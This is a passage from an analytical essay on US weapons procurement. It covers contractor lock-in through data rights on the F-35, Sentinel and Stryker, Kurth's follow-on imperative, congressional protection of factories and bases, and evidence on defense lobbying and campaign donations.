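|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 110 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 130 | 110 | −20 | 140 | 10 |

A company has a strong reason to cut costs under a fixed-price contract, sometimes by lowering quality, but little reason to under a cost-plus contract. Many contracts fall between the two, and the government and the company split any overrun according to a formula.

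The company usually has a better idea than the Pentagon of what the work will cost. If it knows the cost will be 80, it does best to defend the estimate of 100 and ask for a fixed price. If it expects 130, it will argue that the job is too uncertain for anything but a cost-plus contract. A rival with similar knowledge would expose the inflated estimate of 100 by bidding less. Without a rival, the Pentagon relies on a law that requires contractors to disclose and certify their cost data in most large noncompetitive negotiations. Those data help the Pentagon check what past work cost, but are less useful for estimating how many hours the next batch will take.

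### The F-35 and its missing data

Lockheed Martin beat Boeing for the contract to build the F-35 fighter in 2001. The F-35 is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon, mainly because of the cost of operating and maintaining it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimates in *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) that operating and maintaining American F-35s until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion. *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Masoud, 2026) cites an older GAO estimate of more than $1.7 trillion for the whole program, including about $1.3 trillion for upkeep. That leaves roughly $400 billion for developing and buying the aircraft, about a third of the cost of upkeep. For weapons in general, GAO puts upkeep at about 70% of lifetime cost. These figures include pilots' and mechanics' pay, so contractors receive only part of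 the money, but much of what the Pentagon spends on a weapon still comes after the competition has ended.

The Pentagon's position in those years depends on its technical data rights, which are its legal rights to use the designs and software needed to repair a system or to hire someone else to repair it. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the government generally gets unlimited rights to what it paid to develop and narrower rights to what a company developed at its own expense. The government also has unlimited rights to data needed for operation and maintenance, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data". Major repairs often require that kind of data, so the government and contractors regularly disagree about what the exception covers.

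When the F-35 program began, the Pentagon did not secure the data it would need. Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief who was then Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that this approach creates a perpetual monopoly. GAO warned in 2014 that data left out of early contracts might be unaffordable later and asked for a plan, which the program released in July 2025. Military mechanics still can't repair significant corrosion without contractors, who have too few people for the work. Program staff have to use the contractor's computer systems to get up-to-date technical data. The Pentagon owns the F-35 spare parts it has bought but lacks records of how many there are and where they all are, which makes it hard to judge whether it needs more.

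The F-35 has become less reliable. The share of time that an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The program office nevertheless paid fees for performance far below what the services required. In 2021, the contractor could earn part of one fee if the Navy's F-35s were ready for all their missions 7% of the time, against a requirement of 75%. The Navy's actual rate that year was already about 7%, so the target gave the contractor little reason to improve, although a target it couldn't reach might not have motivated it either.

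Missing data explains only part of the decline. In its own review, the program office blamed the program and the services for buying aircraft before paying for enough parts and repair depots. Its recovery plan needs an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031, about half of it for parts and repair materials. A Lockheed Martin study found 48 parts whose suppliers cannot keep up with demand, including the canopy, one of the parts that most often keep the jets from flying. Better data rights would let the Pentagon approach another canopy maker, but that company would still need a factory.

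The Pentagon once paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's F-35 engine, so that two suppliers could compete for each year's orders. From 2006 the Pentagon tried to cancel the alternative engine, but Congress kept funding it. The Pentagon ended the project in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that finishing the engine would cost nearly $3 billion more, with no certainty of savings. GAO had calculated in 2007 that savings of roughly 10–12% would repay the investment still needed at that point.

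Nobody can now check whether the Pentagon or Congress was right about a second manufacturer for the F-35 engine. In 2024, Pratt & Whitney was late with all 123 engines it delivered, according to GAO. A second manufacturer might have helped, unless it had depended on the same struggling suppliers. The dispute also fits poorly with the idea of a single military-industrial interest, because Congress fought the Pentagon's effort to leave Pratt & Whitney without a rival, partly to protect jobs.

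### Sentinel and its single bidder

The Sentinel nuclear missile will replace Minuteman III, which, according to GAO (2025), was designed to last 10 years and has served for more than 50. Boeing and Northrop Grumman both worked on early designs for Sentinel. In July 2019 Boeing announced that it would not bid to develop the missile. Northrop Grumman had bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK a year earlier, and Boeing complained that this gave its competitor an unfair cost advantage. The Air Force went ahead with one bid and in September 2020 awarded Northrop Grumman a $13.3 billion cost-plus development contract. Sentinel therefore had no competing bidder and no fixed price for development, the two things that might have returned the winner's later profits to taxpayers.

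In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that its Sentinel missile program had exceeded the cost limits in the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The act requires the Pentagon to end a program whose cost per unit has risen by at least 25% over its current baseline, or 50% over its original one, unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security and that no alternative would meet the military requirement for less. In July 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified Sentinel, but he withdrew its 2020 approval for full development and ordered a restructuring. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027* gives the new projected cost as $140.9 billion.

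The finding that no cheaper alternative existed is weaker than it sounds, because the law counts only alternatives that meet the requirement, and the military writes the requirement. A proposal to buy fewer missiles would probably not qualify, however much it saved. Any sensible comparison also counts only future spending, which favored Sentinel because money had already been spent on it. The $140.9 billion figure assumed changes to the program, and Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the unmodified version at nearly $160 billion.

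Little of this shows that Northrop Grumman exploited its position. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that officials blame the construction work rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but found much of it too old or too expensive to upgrade and decided in spring 2025 to dig new silos. It now plans 450 of them and may have to buy land for 120. But GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman is developing software so slowly that program officials worry about whether it can finish in time. Because no other company bid in 2020, those officials have no ready replacement.

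Delay further weakens the Pentagon's position, because holding out against Northrop Grumman means relying longer on missiles that are already old. In February 2026 GAO gave March 2028 as the date of the first flight of Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III. That is about four years late, though the Air Force has also announced a launch in 2027. GAO warned that the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

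The new price of the Sentinel ICBM is still unsettled. Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) reported in February that program managers dismissed GAO's concerns as out of date. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that the cost figures were not ready. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December that the Pentagon was close to approving full development again. By then, work had continued for more than two years without that approval.

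### Official optimism and Boeing's losses

Government decisions cause many overruns. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and attributes this partly to overly optimistic schedules and overly prescriptive requirements. Even on a route meant for quick projects, 18 of 40 programs since 2018 started with technology that was not ready.

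Sentinel's silos fit this pattern. *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that Sentinel accounted for 73% of one year's cost growth across the Pentagon's major weapons. Officials also have a reason to believe low estimates, since a service is more likely to get a program started if it looks cheap. We therefore can't tell from an overrun alone whether the company misled the government or both preferred not to examine the estimate closely.

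Boeing's recent losses are stronger evidence that lock-in does not guarantee profits. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the KC-46 tanker aircraft, which it agreed to develop under a fixed-price contract in 2011. It has also lost more than $1 billion on the T-7A training jet and more than $2 billion on the new presidential aircraft. Some of the underbidding was evidently deliberate, since Boeing recorded $691 million in charges on the T-7A and a Navy drone in 2018, shortly after winning both contracts.

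Boeing bid low on these contracts, as in the model, but it has not recovered the money. For the tanker, one reason is that the contract also limited the prices of later production aircraft, so there was much less to renegotiate once Boeing was the only supplier. Even so, the Air Force is getting all three aircraft years late. Fixed prices protect the government only for as many aircraft as the contract covers. In 2025 the Air Force decided to buy up to 75 more tankers from Boeing without a new competition, which gives the company a chance to negotiate better prices. A company that has lost billions on fixed-price contracts will be reluctant to sign another.

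### What it would cost to keep a choice

A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs, which GAO summarizes, suggests that missing data is a common problem. Half the programs lacked data or rights they needed to hold competitions or do their own repairs, and nearly half thought the contractor's asking price was unreasonable, though buyers often think that. GAO also found lock-in at all five programs it examined closely, but it had chosen programs with known data problems.

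The Army's Stryker armored vehicle comes closest to a controlled comparison. The Army tried repeatedly to get unlimited data rights for the basic vehicle and failed, and in 2024 it signed a noncompetitive support contract with the manufacturer for about $534 million over five years. When it bought a new gun system for the Stryker, it gave bidders credit for offering more data, and it received a complete data package. The gun system is a smaller purchase, so the comparison is imperfect, but it probably helped that the Army asked for the data while companies were still competing. Where the Army does hold data, it has opened some support work to competition. Hooper (2025), in *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants*, argues that contracts without competition become inevitable once one company owns and manages a whole program. Hooper, who works for a firm that advises small defense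 businesses, is right about the tendency, but the Army's experience with the Stryker shows that a buyer can reopen parts of a program to competition.

The military can also buy a weapon's technical data late in a program. The Navy obtained a full data package for its F/A-18 fighter with its final order of aircraft, while it still had something to offer the manufacturer. In return, the manufacturer kept the first right to make new parts and safety-critical items.

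Buying data rights creates problems besides the expense. Officials can't know at the start which drawings they will want in thirty years, and GAO notes that asking for too many can raise the price or drive away bidders, which would undermine the competition the rights are meant to protect. Officials also have to check the data they receive. The F/A-18 office examines a 5% sample and has rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked them with improper restrictions. Even with a perfect set of drawings, a new supplier would still need tooling and trained staff.

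Masoud proposes that the Pentagon negotiate options to buy extra data at set prices while companies are still competing, and deposit critical data with a third party that could release it if a supplier failed. Options make sense because the Pentagon can't be sure it will need the extra data, and would buy it only if it did. Masoud's cost comparison is less convincing. It compares the few billion dollars that these and other measures would cost with the trillions that the programs cost, but it should compare the cost of the measures with how much they would save, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

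If qualifying a second supplier costs $3 billion and competition lowers prices by 10%, the Pentagon has to buy $30 billion worth of the product before it recovers the money. It needs to buy even more if splitting the orders makes each factory less efficient. A second supplier could save money on engines or rocket motors, which the military buys in large numbers for decades, but it makes little sense for an entire missile system like Sentinel. A second supplier can also be worth having in case of war, since one factory may not be able to raise output quickly.

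Another approach is to separate development from production. *Processes of Weapon Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) recounts how Robert Perry of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described France's use of this approach to Congress in 1971. France paid for aircraft development under separate contracts and did not commit to production until it was confident that the design worked. The manufacturer Dassault averaged one prototype a year for nearly 20 years at low cost. A company that makes its money from prototypes has less reason to underbid for development and recover the money later. However, Perry admitted that European firms struggled with complex electronics. Modern fighters depend on electronics far more than those of the 1960s did.

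Changing the law may be the cheapest way to make suppliers easier to replace. GAO has asked Congress to clarify how the exception for manufacturing data applies when the military needs that data for repairs. Companies would presumably raise their bids to cover a broader right to the data, but they would set that price while they still had rivals. Congress left a wider right-to-repair rule out of the defense act it passed in December 2025. GAO also recommended that the Pentagon collect and share what programs have learned about escaping lock-in, and it still listed that recommendation as open as of September 2026.

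## Factories, jobs and votes in Congress

Lock-in helps explain why the Pentagon stays with a supplier once work on a weapon has begun, but not why the same supplier so often gets the contract for the next one. In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), the political scientist James Kurth proposed that the supplier gets the next contract because its factory would otherwise run out of work. He called this the "follow-on imperative". If he was right, contractors' needs influence what the government buys and when, as well as the price it pays.

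### The follow-on imperative

Kurth restated the argument to Congress in September 1977, and the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) contains his evidence. He identified nine major aerospace production lines and argued that a line about to fall idle gets a new contract, usually for a better version of what it already makes. Because design takes time, he expected a new aircraft contract about three years before the old production ended, and a new missile contract about two years before. The official explanation is that a service that needs a weapon picks the most cost-effective design.

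This does not require a plot. Senior officers see a large, experienced workforce as a national resource and think it reckless to let one disperse. The company's managers, shareholders, bankers and workers naturally agree. Kurth's dates for eight of the handovers are these:

| Production line | Work that ended | Work that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | B-58 bomber, 1962 | F-111 fighter-bomber, in development from 1962 |
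| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft, in production from 1966 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III, in production from 1968 |
| Lockheed Missiles and Space | Polaris missile, 1968 | Poseidon missile, in production from 1968 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5A transport, in production from 1968 |
| Grumman | Parts of the F-111 and the Apollo spacecraft, 1972 | F-14 fighter, in production from 1972 |
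| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, 1972 | F-15 fighter, in production from 1973 |
| General Dynamics | F-111, 1974 | F-16 fighter, in development from 1974 |

The dates are less striking than they look, because the Navy had no reason to keep buying Polaris once Poseidon was ready. Polaris's last year would have matched Poseidon's first whatever the motive. The dates when development started are more informative, and they follow a less regular pattern. General Dynamics began developing the F-111 only in the year its B-58 work ended, and did not start production until 1966.

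Kurth said the theory could perhaps explain who got the contract, and for what kind of system, in 15 of 17 major awards from 1960 to 1977. Some of the 15 are weak matches. One was for modifications to existing transports, another was for a large fighter-bomber counted as the successor to a small bomber, and a third was for the B-1 bomber, whose development began six years after work ended on its supposed predecessor, the B-70. Without those three, the theory fits 12 of 17 awards. That is still more than chance would predict, since Kurth listed three plausible makers of large bombers and six of fighters. But choosing companies for their experience would also produce more matches than chance, because a company that has just built a transport probably knows more about building transports than its rivals do.

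Kurth's answer to this objection is his best evidence. The boards that evaluated the bids preferred Boeing for the F-111 and the C-5A, and Martin for Apollo, on technical grounds. Higher officials overruled them and gave the contracts to General Dynamics, Lockheed and North American respectively, each of which fits the follow-on pattern. These cases show that technical merit did not decide who won, but officials may have overruled the boards over price rather than to fill the winner's empty factory. There are also only three cases, and the government kept the boards' other recommendations secret, so nobody knows how often the incumbent was also the technical favorite.

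Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Kurth, accepted the pattern but explained it differently. In his account, a company without work puts its best engineers on the next proposal and offers a very low price. A busy company has its best people on existing projects and may still be losing money on its last low bid. The first company therefore wins without anyone at the Pentagon trying to rescue it. Kurth granted that some awards happened this way. The two explanations differ on whether the government needed the weapon, and the pattern of winners can't show which is right.

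Gansler also gave a counterexample. The Navy wanted about 300 helicopters, and the manufacturer Vertol badly needed the order, but the Pentagon gave it to a company that already had more than 1,000 similar helicopters to build, because adding to an existing line was cheaper. A later counterexample is Grumman's F-14 line, which closed in 1992 with no new fighter to replace it.

Kurth's forecasts did moderately well. In 1977 he saw that four production lines were running out of work. He expected Boeing to receive either the MX missile or the cruise missile, and it won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980. He expected pressure to keep Vought's A-7 line open through exports, with Pakistan a possible customer. According to Todd, the line survived until the mid-1980s, in its later years because of "add-ons". Kurth also predicted pressure to turn the C-5A into a platform for launching missiles,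 but that never became a program.

*Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (Kurth, 1984) is more modest about the theory. It finds that strategic and bureaucratic explanations work better for the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Yet Minuteman III and Poseidon, the missiles that carried those warheads, both count as successes in the list of 15. The theory may correctly predict that Boeing will build the next missile without explaining much about why the country wants one. Kurth told Congress that the Trident missile fitted his pattern and could be defended on national interest alone.

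### Surplus lines after the Cold War

A Pentagon study in the 1970s estimated that the aircraft industry was using about 40% of its capacity and that the unused capacity cost the government $300–500 million a year. Idle buildings and machines accounted for at most a quarter of that. The rest paid mainly for engineers, marketers and administrators whom companies kept on in the hope of new business. Dale Church, the Pentagon official who presented the study, said that Congress had not always agreed with the department about which production lines to close.

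The end of the Cold War made the problem worse. In *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, a 1997 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz counted seven lines making military aircraft, six private yards building large warships and five helicopter companies that depended entirely on military orders. The country had 16,000 main battle tanks, but they calculated that the Army's six heavy divisions and the Marines needed 2,100, plus some for the reserves, training and losses. They also compared 7,500 front-line fighters with the roughly 2,000 that the Air Force fielded, which exaggerates the surplus because the Navy and Marines fly fighters too.

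The mergers of the 1990s had closed few factories by then. Lockheed Martin still had aircraft lines in California, Texas and Georgia, and the companies that formed Northrop Grumman still ran all nine of their aircraft structure plants. A merged company that keeps every plant open saves little on overhead, which may be one reason Carril and Duggan found no fall in program costs after mergers.

In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* (1999), Gholz and Sapolsky blame the surplus of weapons plants on "Congress's pork barrel instincts" rather than on any military need. They propose that the government buy out the unneeded plants once, paying workers and towns as well as companies, instead of ordering weapons every year to keep the plants open. They point out that the Pentagon had persuaded its own civilian staff to leave for $25,000 each. The proposal also suggests a test of who is behind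 the lobbying. Compensating the company should be enough if shareholders are the obstacle, but a plan that pays only the company will fail in Congress if the obstacle is local voters. Gholz and Sapolsky thought it was local voters, because payments for merger costs had gone mostly to companies, which left workers and mayors with every reason to fight closures.

Their account omits the value of spare capacity. A second shipyard can be valuable even when current orders would fill only one, whereas a surplus of tanks is a good reason to stop buying them. Kurth and Gansler both thought the country had too many aircraft production lines in 1977, but they would still have kept several competitors.

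### Three claims about Congress

People who call defense spending a jobs program may mean that powerful members of Congress steer contracts to their own districts, that contractors spread work across districts to gain votes, or that members whose districts depend on defense vote for more defense spending. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

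Plenty of anecdotes support the claim that powerful members of Congress attract defense contracts. Sapolsky and Gholz quote a retired general, Robert Gard, who said in 1995 that the government was buying some major weapons "to keep up employment in states with influential members of Congress". Kurth observed that six of his nine production lines were in California, Texas and New York, which carry great weight in presidential elections, but large states have a lot of factories of every kind. The effect of committee seats is also hard to isolate, because a member from a shipbuilding district will try to join the committee that authorizes ships. Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey followed military contracts by state over several decades and found that committee seats brought contracts, but also that states with a lot of defense work were more likely to have the seats. Simply comparing states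 with and without members on the committees would therefore exaggerate the effect of a seat.

Contractors can spread work through subcontracts. About half of the $37 billion in Pentagon contracts awarded in one year of the early 1970s went to subcontractors, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *The Acquisition of Weapons Systems* (1974). Rebecca Thorpe mapped the locations of leading defense companies and used federal procurement records to trace the money to subcontractors, as described in *Perpetuating the US Military Economy*, the opening chapter of Thorpe's book *The American Warfare State*. Contracts and subcontracts reach every state and most congressional districts, and they have spread into rural and semirural areas, where defense can account for a large share of local jobs.

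The map is consistent with a political strategy, but it would look much the same if companies only wanted cheap land, lower wages and specialized suppliers. Better evidence would be a contractor that passed over a cheaper supplier to gain a foothold in a useful district, or a member who changed sides after a subcontract arrived. Gansler's testimony about the 1970s is evidence against the political explanation. As orders fell, prime contractors took work back from subcontractors to fill their own plants. A company that valued votes above all would have done the opposite, because it most needs support in Congress when orders are falling.

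Most statistical studies have found little evidence that local defense spending sways votes in Congress. Like the early work on hawkishness that Rosen summarized, Stephen Cobb's 1976 study of the House found little connection between a district's defense spending and its member's votes. Thorpe agrees that most quantitative research finds no systematic effect, or finds one in only a handful of cases.

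These results are weaker evidence against the thesis than they appear. A member can oppose a war and still fight to save the local missile plant, so a measure of general hawkishness may miss that effort. When Congress passes a defense bill by a large majority, votes also vary too little for district spending to explain much, and members have already done much of the bargaining in committee.

Thorpe's main objection is that earlier studies treated a defense dollar as equally important everywhere. Suppose two districts each have an aircraft plant with 5,000 workers. In the first, a machinist who loses a job can apply to several other manufacturers. In the second, the only other work is mostly farming. Thorpe argues that the second district's member of Congress feels much more pressure, and that researchers should measure how central defense is to the local economy rather than how much defense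 money it receives. If dependence made members 20 percentage points more likely to support military spending, but only in a tenth of the districts with defense work, the average effect across all those districts would be 2 points, which a study could easily miss.

Using this measure, Thorpe finds that economic reliance on the industry pushes a critical subset of members to support defense spending, whatever their views on national security. This is plausible, and it fits the case studies better than the claim that there is no effect. But rural districts also tend to elect conservatives, who often favor a strong military whether or not there is a plant nearby, so the finding depends on how well the study separates economic reliance from ideology. Searching for a subgroup that shows an effect also makes it easier to find one by chance.

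Thorpe takes the argument further, toward the strong version of the military-industrial complex thesis. Because Congress keeps a large military permanently funded, presidents can send it into action without first asking for money. Before the Second World War, Congress usually cut the forces sharply after each war, so a president who wanted to fight again had to ask Congress for more. Factory politics could therefore make wars easier to start even if no contractor wanted one. But the factories may not be the main reason the budget stayed high, because the Cold War, which began soon after the Second World War, could also explain it.

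### The B-1 bomber

The B-1 is a useful case because the government cancelled it and later revived it with the same manufacturer. The government had earlier cancelled another Air Force bomber, the B-70, after two prototypes. North American, which built them, later became Rockwell International and won the contract to develop the B-1. By November 1973 the expected price had risen from $35.8 million to $56 million per aircraft, and senators were questioning the Air Force's assumptions about inflation. Gansler recalled continuous controversy in the Pentagon and Congress over the bomber's cost-effectiveness.

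President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 in June 1977 and chose to arm existing B-52 bombers with cruise missiles. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing that September, said that 9,000 people had been put out of work overnight. Kurth replied that Rockwell also had the space shuttle and that many employees could move to other jobs in southern California. Proxmire objected that the two programs were in different divisions and plants, so the company might be in fairly good shape while the person who had worked on the B-1 was still unemployed. Voters near the bomber plant could therefore be dissatisfied even if a shuttle contract satisfied Rockwell's shareholders.

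Research money kept the test program going after the cancellation. In October 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered 100 aircraft of a revised design, the B-1B. Todd concludes that the bomber and the shuttle together sustained Rockwell's aerospace business into the late 1980s.

Supporters of the follow-on theory can point to the eventual order, but it came four years after the line ran out of production work. A theory that allows delays of that length, and counts a NASA contract as compensation in the meantime, is hard to refute. In both 1977 and 1981, Rockwell wanted the contract and the Air Force wanted a bomber, and the workers had more reason to want one after the layoffs. None of those interests can explain why the government's decision changed. The obvious differences are a new president who had campaigned on rearmament and a worse relationship with the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan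 in 1979. The threat explanation and ordinary electoral politics explain the decision to produce the aircraft better than the contractor's needs do.

The contractor and the Air Force probably had more influence between the two decisions. Without continued testing, Reagan would have had to start a bomber almost from scratch, which would have cost more and taken longer. Keeping a weapon in research is much cheaper than buying it, so its supporters can win research funding and wait for a friendlier president. The cancellation also benefited Boeing, which got the cruise missile, so the arms industry had no single interest in the B-1.

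### When Congress overrules the Pentagon

Congress can buy equipment that a military service did not request and can forbid the service to retire equipment it no longer wants. In *Politics and Procurement* (2014), Brian Davis, then a major in the Marine Corps, examines the three reasons members usually give for such decisions: helping new companies enter the market, filling gaps in national security, and preserving industrial skills. He tests them on contracts for a small company called Digital Fusion, on the Abrams tank and on the Seawolf submarine. He finds all three reasons unconvincing and concludes that members use procurement to stimulate their local economies. He blames a system that forces members to choose between their districts and the country, rather than their morals.

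Davis too readily treats the Pentagon's request as the measure of what the country needs. He argues that layers of review remove each service's bias toward its favorite projects, but the optimistic estimates behind recent programs suggest that the bias survives. A service can also leave a popular item out of its request, expecting Congress to put it back, and spend the money on something else. An addition by Congress shows that it disagreed with the Pentagon's request, but not who wanted the change or whether they were right.

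A contractor's lobbying clearly helped keep a second shipyard in the submarine business. The Navy decided in 1995 to have all its submarines built at Electric Boat in Connecticut. Newport News, a rival shipyard in Virginia, lobbied hard against being shut out, and in 1996 Congress gave it a contract for an attack submarine over the Navy's objections. Sapolsky and Gholz cite this as waste. The decision looks better in hindsight, because the Navy now uses both yards and still cannot get submarines as fast as it wants them, though Congress may not have foreseen the shortage.

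Congress's funding of the Abrams tank is harder to attribute. The Army wanted to pause work at the country's only tank plant, which General Dynamics operates in Lima, Ohio. Congress instead added $436 million for tank upgrades across fiscal years 2012 and 2013. The company and the local workforce wanted the same thing, so the outcome can't show which of them mattered more. Their supporters argued that the plant's skills would be costly to rebuild. The argument has some merit, but an earlier shortage suggests that the assembly plant may be the wrong thing to protect. Gansler recalled that when Congress asked for more tanks after the 1973 Middle East war, the tank factories had spare capacity, but production could not rise because the only supplier of large steel castings preferred commercial work.

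Congress protected the A-10 attack aircraft even though no manufacturer was hoping to sell more of them. In its budget for fiscal year 2015, the Air Force proposed retiring the whole fleet, which it estimated would save $4.2 billion over five years, but Congress forbade it. Nobody had built an A-10 since 1984, although some companies did earn money from repairs and new wings. The resistance came largely from members with A-10 bases in their states, and from soldiers and veterans who valued an aircraft designed to protect troops on the ground. Local jobs and a dispute over military needs seem to have been enough to block the retirement.

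*The Many Lines of Defense* describes procurement as a shifting balance among companies, services and legislators rather than the work of a single complex. That fits these cases, in which a different combination of opponents defeated the service each time.

Boeing's St. Louis factory, listed under McDonnell in Kurth's table, is a recent example. The Navy requested no F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters for fiscal year 2022, but Congress bought 12 for nearly $1 billion. In March 2025, with the Super Hornet line due to close in 2027, the Air Force chose Boeing over Lockheed Martin to build its next fighter, the F-47. Kurth's theory would have predicted this choice because Lockheed Martin still had the F-35 to build. Gansler's would have too, because Boeing had more reason to make an attractive offer. Determining which theory better explains the choice would require seeing the two bids, which remain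 secret.

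## Lobbying, campaign money and officials who move into industry

A weapons factory in a member of Congress's district gives that member a reason to support the weapon, even if its maker never hires a lobbyist. The big contractors still hire hundreds of lobbyists, donate to campaigns and recruit retired generals. These efforts mostly bring modest advantages that may help a company win contracts or get better terms. They rarely involve buying a contract outright, which would be a crime.

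### What companies get for their money

Lobbyists sell access to people who can change a decision. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, found that six lobbying firms led by President Donald Trump's fundraisers or former staff earned $145 million in 2025 from new clients, including defense contractors. Many of the best-paying clients signed up after the 2024 election. They were presumably paying for the people the lobbyists knew, since a new president doesn't change how a radar works or how the Pentagon writes a contract.

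Lobbyists also supply text for legislation. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024) credits Northrop Grumman with a section of the 2024 defense authorization act that lets the Pentagon raise prices on existing fixed-price contracts to cover inflation. In 2022, Pentagon guidance had said that companies should generally bear the risk of inflation. The section permits price increases but doesn't require them, so it strengthened contractors' bargaining position without itself giving them money. Such clauses are good targets for lobbyists because few voters would notice them.

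Former officials bring their new employers information about coming requirements. A retired officer knows which problems worry a service's leaders and which programs its planners mean to fund, so the employer can start research or line up subcontractors before the Pentagon asks for bids. Sharing this information leaves almost no public record, and nobody has a good estimate of what it is worth.

Campaign donations buy goodwill. Companies with federal contracts may not donate directly to federal candidates, so they run political action committees (PACs), which collect money from employees and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Greg Williams of POGO told Military Times (2026) that donations don't translate straightforwardly into contracts, and pointed to the industry's push for looser purchasing rules. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House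 Armed Services Committee, introduced one such bill, the SPEED Act. NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Rogers received $68,000 from the industry and Smith about $130,000. Smith replied that he opposed both the war with Iran and the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion budget request, and that no contribution would change that. Contractors evidently give to whoever holds the post, including people who vote against them.

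### The totals

The defense industry spent $139 million on lobbying in 2023 and employed 904 lobbyists, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which uses data from the nonprofit OpenSecrets. Over ten years, it spent nearly $1.3 billion on lobbying. Contractors' PACs, employees and related groups contributed $53.6 million in the 2020 election cycle and $34.8 million in the 2022 midterms. From 2017 to 2022, 57% of contributions went to Republicans and 43% to Democrats.

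More recent figures are less complete. NOTUS counted $4.7 million from PACs tied to 11 contractors in the first three months of 2026. PaidForPolitics' *Defense* (2026) puts contractors' campaign donations for the whole 2026 cycle at $7.7 million, evidently using a narrower definition. Bloomberg Government reports that lobbying filings on defense rose 14% from 2024 to 2025, so the 2023 lobbying total probably understates current spending. None of these totals includes contractors' grants to think tanks or the separate political spending of AI companies.

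These sums are small compared with the contracts. The Pentagon awards private firms roughly $480 billion a year, and the companies spend about three cents on lobbying for every $100 they receive. Defense accounts for about 3% of the roughly $5.3 billion spent on all federal lobbying in 2025. Defense lobbying has doubled from about $60 million a year before 2001, but the Pentagon's budget grew faster, and most of the increase in lobbying is inflation, since prices rose by roughly 70% in that time.

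Contractors also do much of their lobbying against each other. After the Pentagon announced that it no longer needed the alternative F-35 engine, General Electric, Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney all sharply increased their lobbying, the first two to save the engine and Pratt & Whitney to have it cancelled. Their combined spending indicates how much was at stake, but not how much the industry influenced the government.

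### Who got the money after September 11

Companies with large contracts can afford more lobbyists, so finding that companies that lobby win more contracts is weak evidence that lobbying works. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) instead examines a sudden increase in Pentagon spending that contractors did not cause. The Pentagon prepared its budget request for fiscal year 2002 a year before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its request for 2003 in the months just after them. Defense contracts then rose 25% in a single year, from $170 billion to $212 billion. If connections made no difference, connected and unconnected companies with similar abilities should have shared equally in the increase.

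They did not. Ağca and Igan report how much contracts grew for companies with three kinds of connection, and for those without:

| Connection | Growth with it | Growth without it | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company lobbied | 47% | 11% | 1.47 / 1.11 = 1.32 |
| Its PAC gave to winning candidates | 40% | 12% | 1.40 / 1.12 = 1.25 |
| A director had ties to the Pentagon | 55% | 14% | 1.55 / 1.14 = 1.36 |

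The first ratio matches the paper's main finding, that contracts were about one-third larger for firms that lobbied. For a typical company, with $1.9 million in contracts before the attacks, the difference was around $660,000. Ağca and Igan compare this with the most any firm in their sample spent on lobbying, $13.5 million, and call it a return of 5%. That calculation is odd, because a company that spent $13.5 million to gain $660,000 in revenue would have lost nearly all the money it spent, and a typical company spends far less.

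In a 2015 draft, Ağca and Igan argued that the lobbying caused the larger contracts, because nobody had foreseen the attacks. They also reported a bigger effect in that draft, with contracts nearly doubling for firms that lobbied, and found nothing similar in contracts from other government agencies. They later dropped the causal claim, and in the 2022 version of *The Lion's Share* they acknowledge that the data "do not allow identification of a causal link".

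They were right to drop it. The attacks were a surprise, but companies had not decided at random whether to lobby. Only 4% of the defense contractors in the draft's sample lobbied, and they probably differed from the rest in ways that mattered to the Pentagon when it needed to buy quickly. The draft also measured lobbying over the whole of 2001, including the months after the attacks, when any company could see that money was coming.

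Later work shows that a company's prospects affect how much it lobbies. *Doing More for Less?* (Ağca, Igan and colleagues, 2025) finds that after the automatic budget cuts of March 2013, companies with little exposure to the cuts reduced their lobbying, while heavily exposed companies maintained or increased theirs. Here the change in government spending caused the change in lobbying, whereas critics of the industry usually have in mind lobbying's effect on spending.

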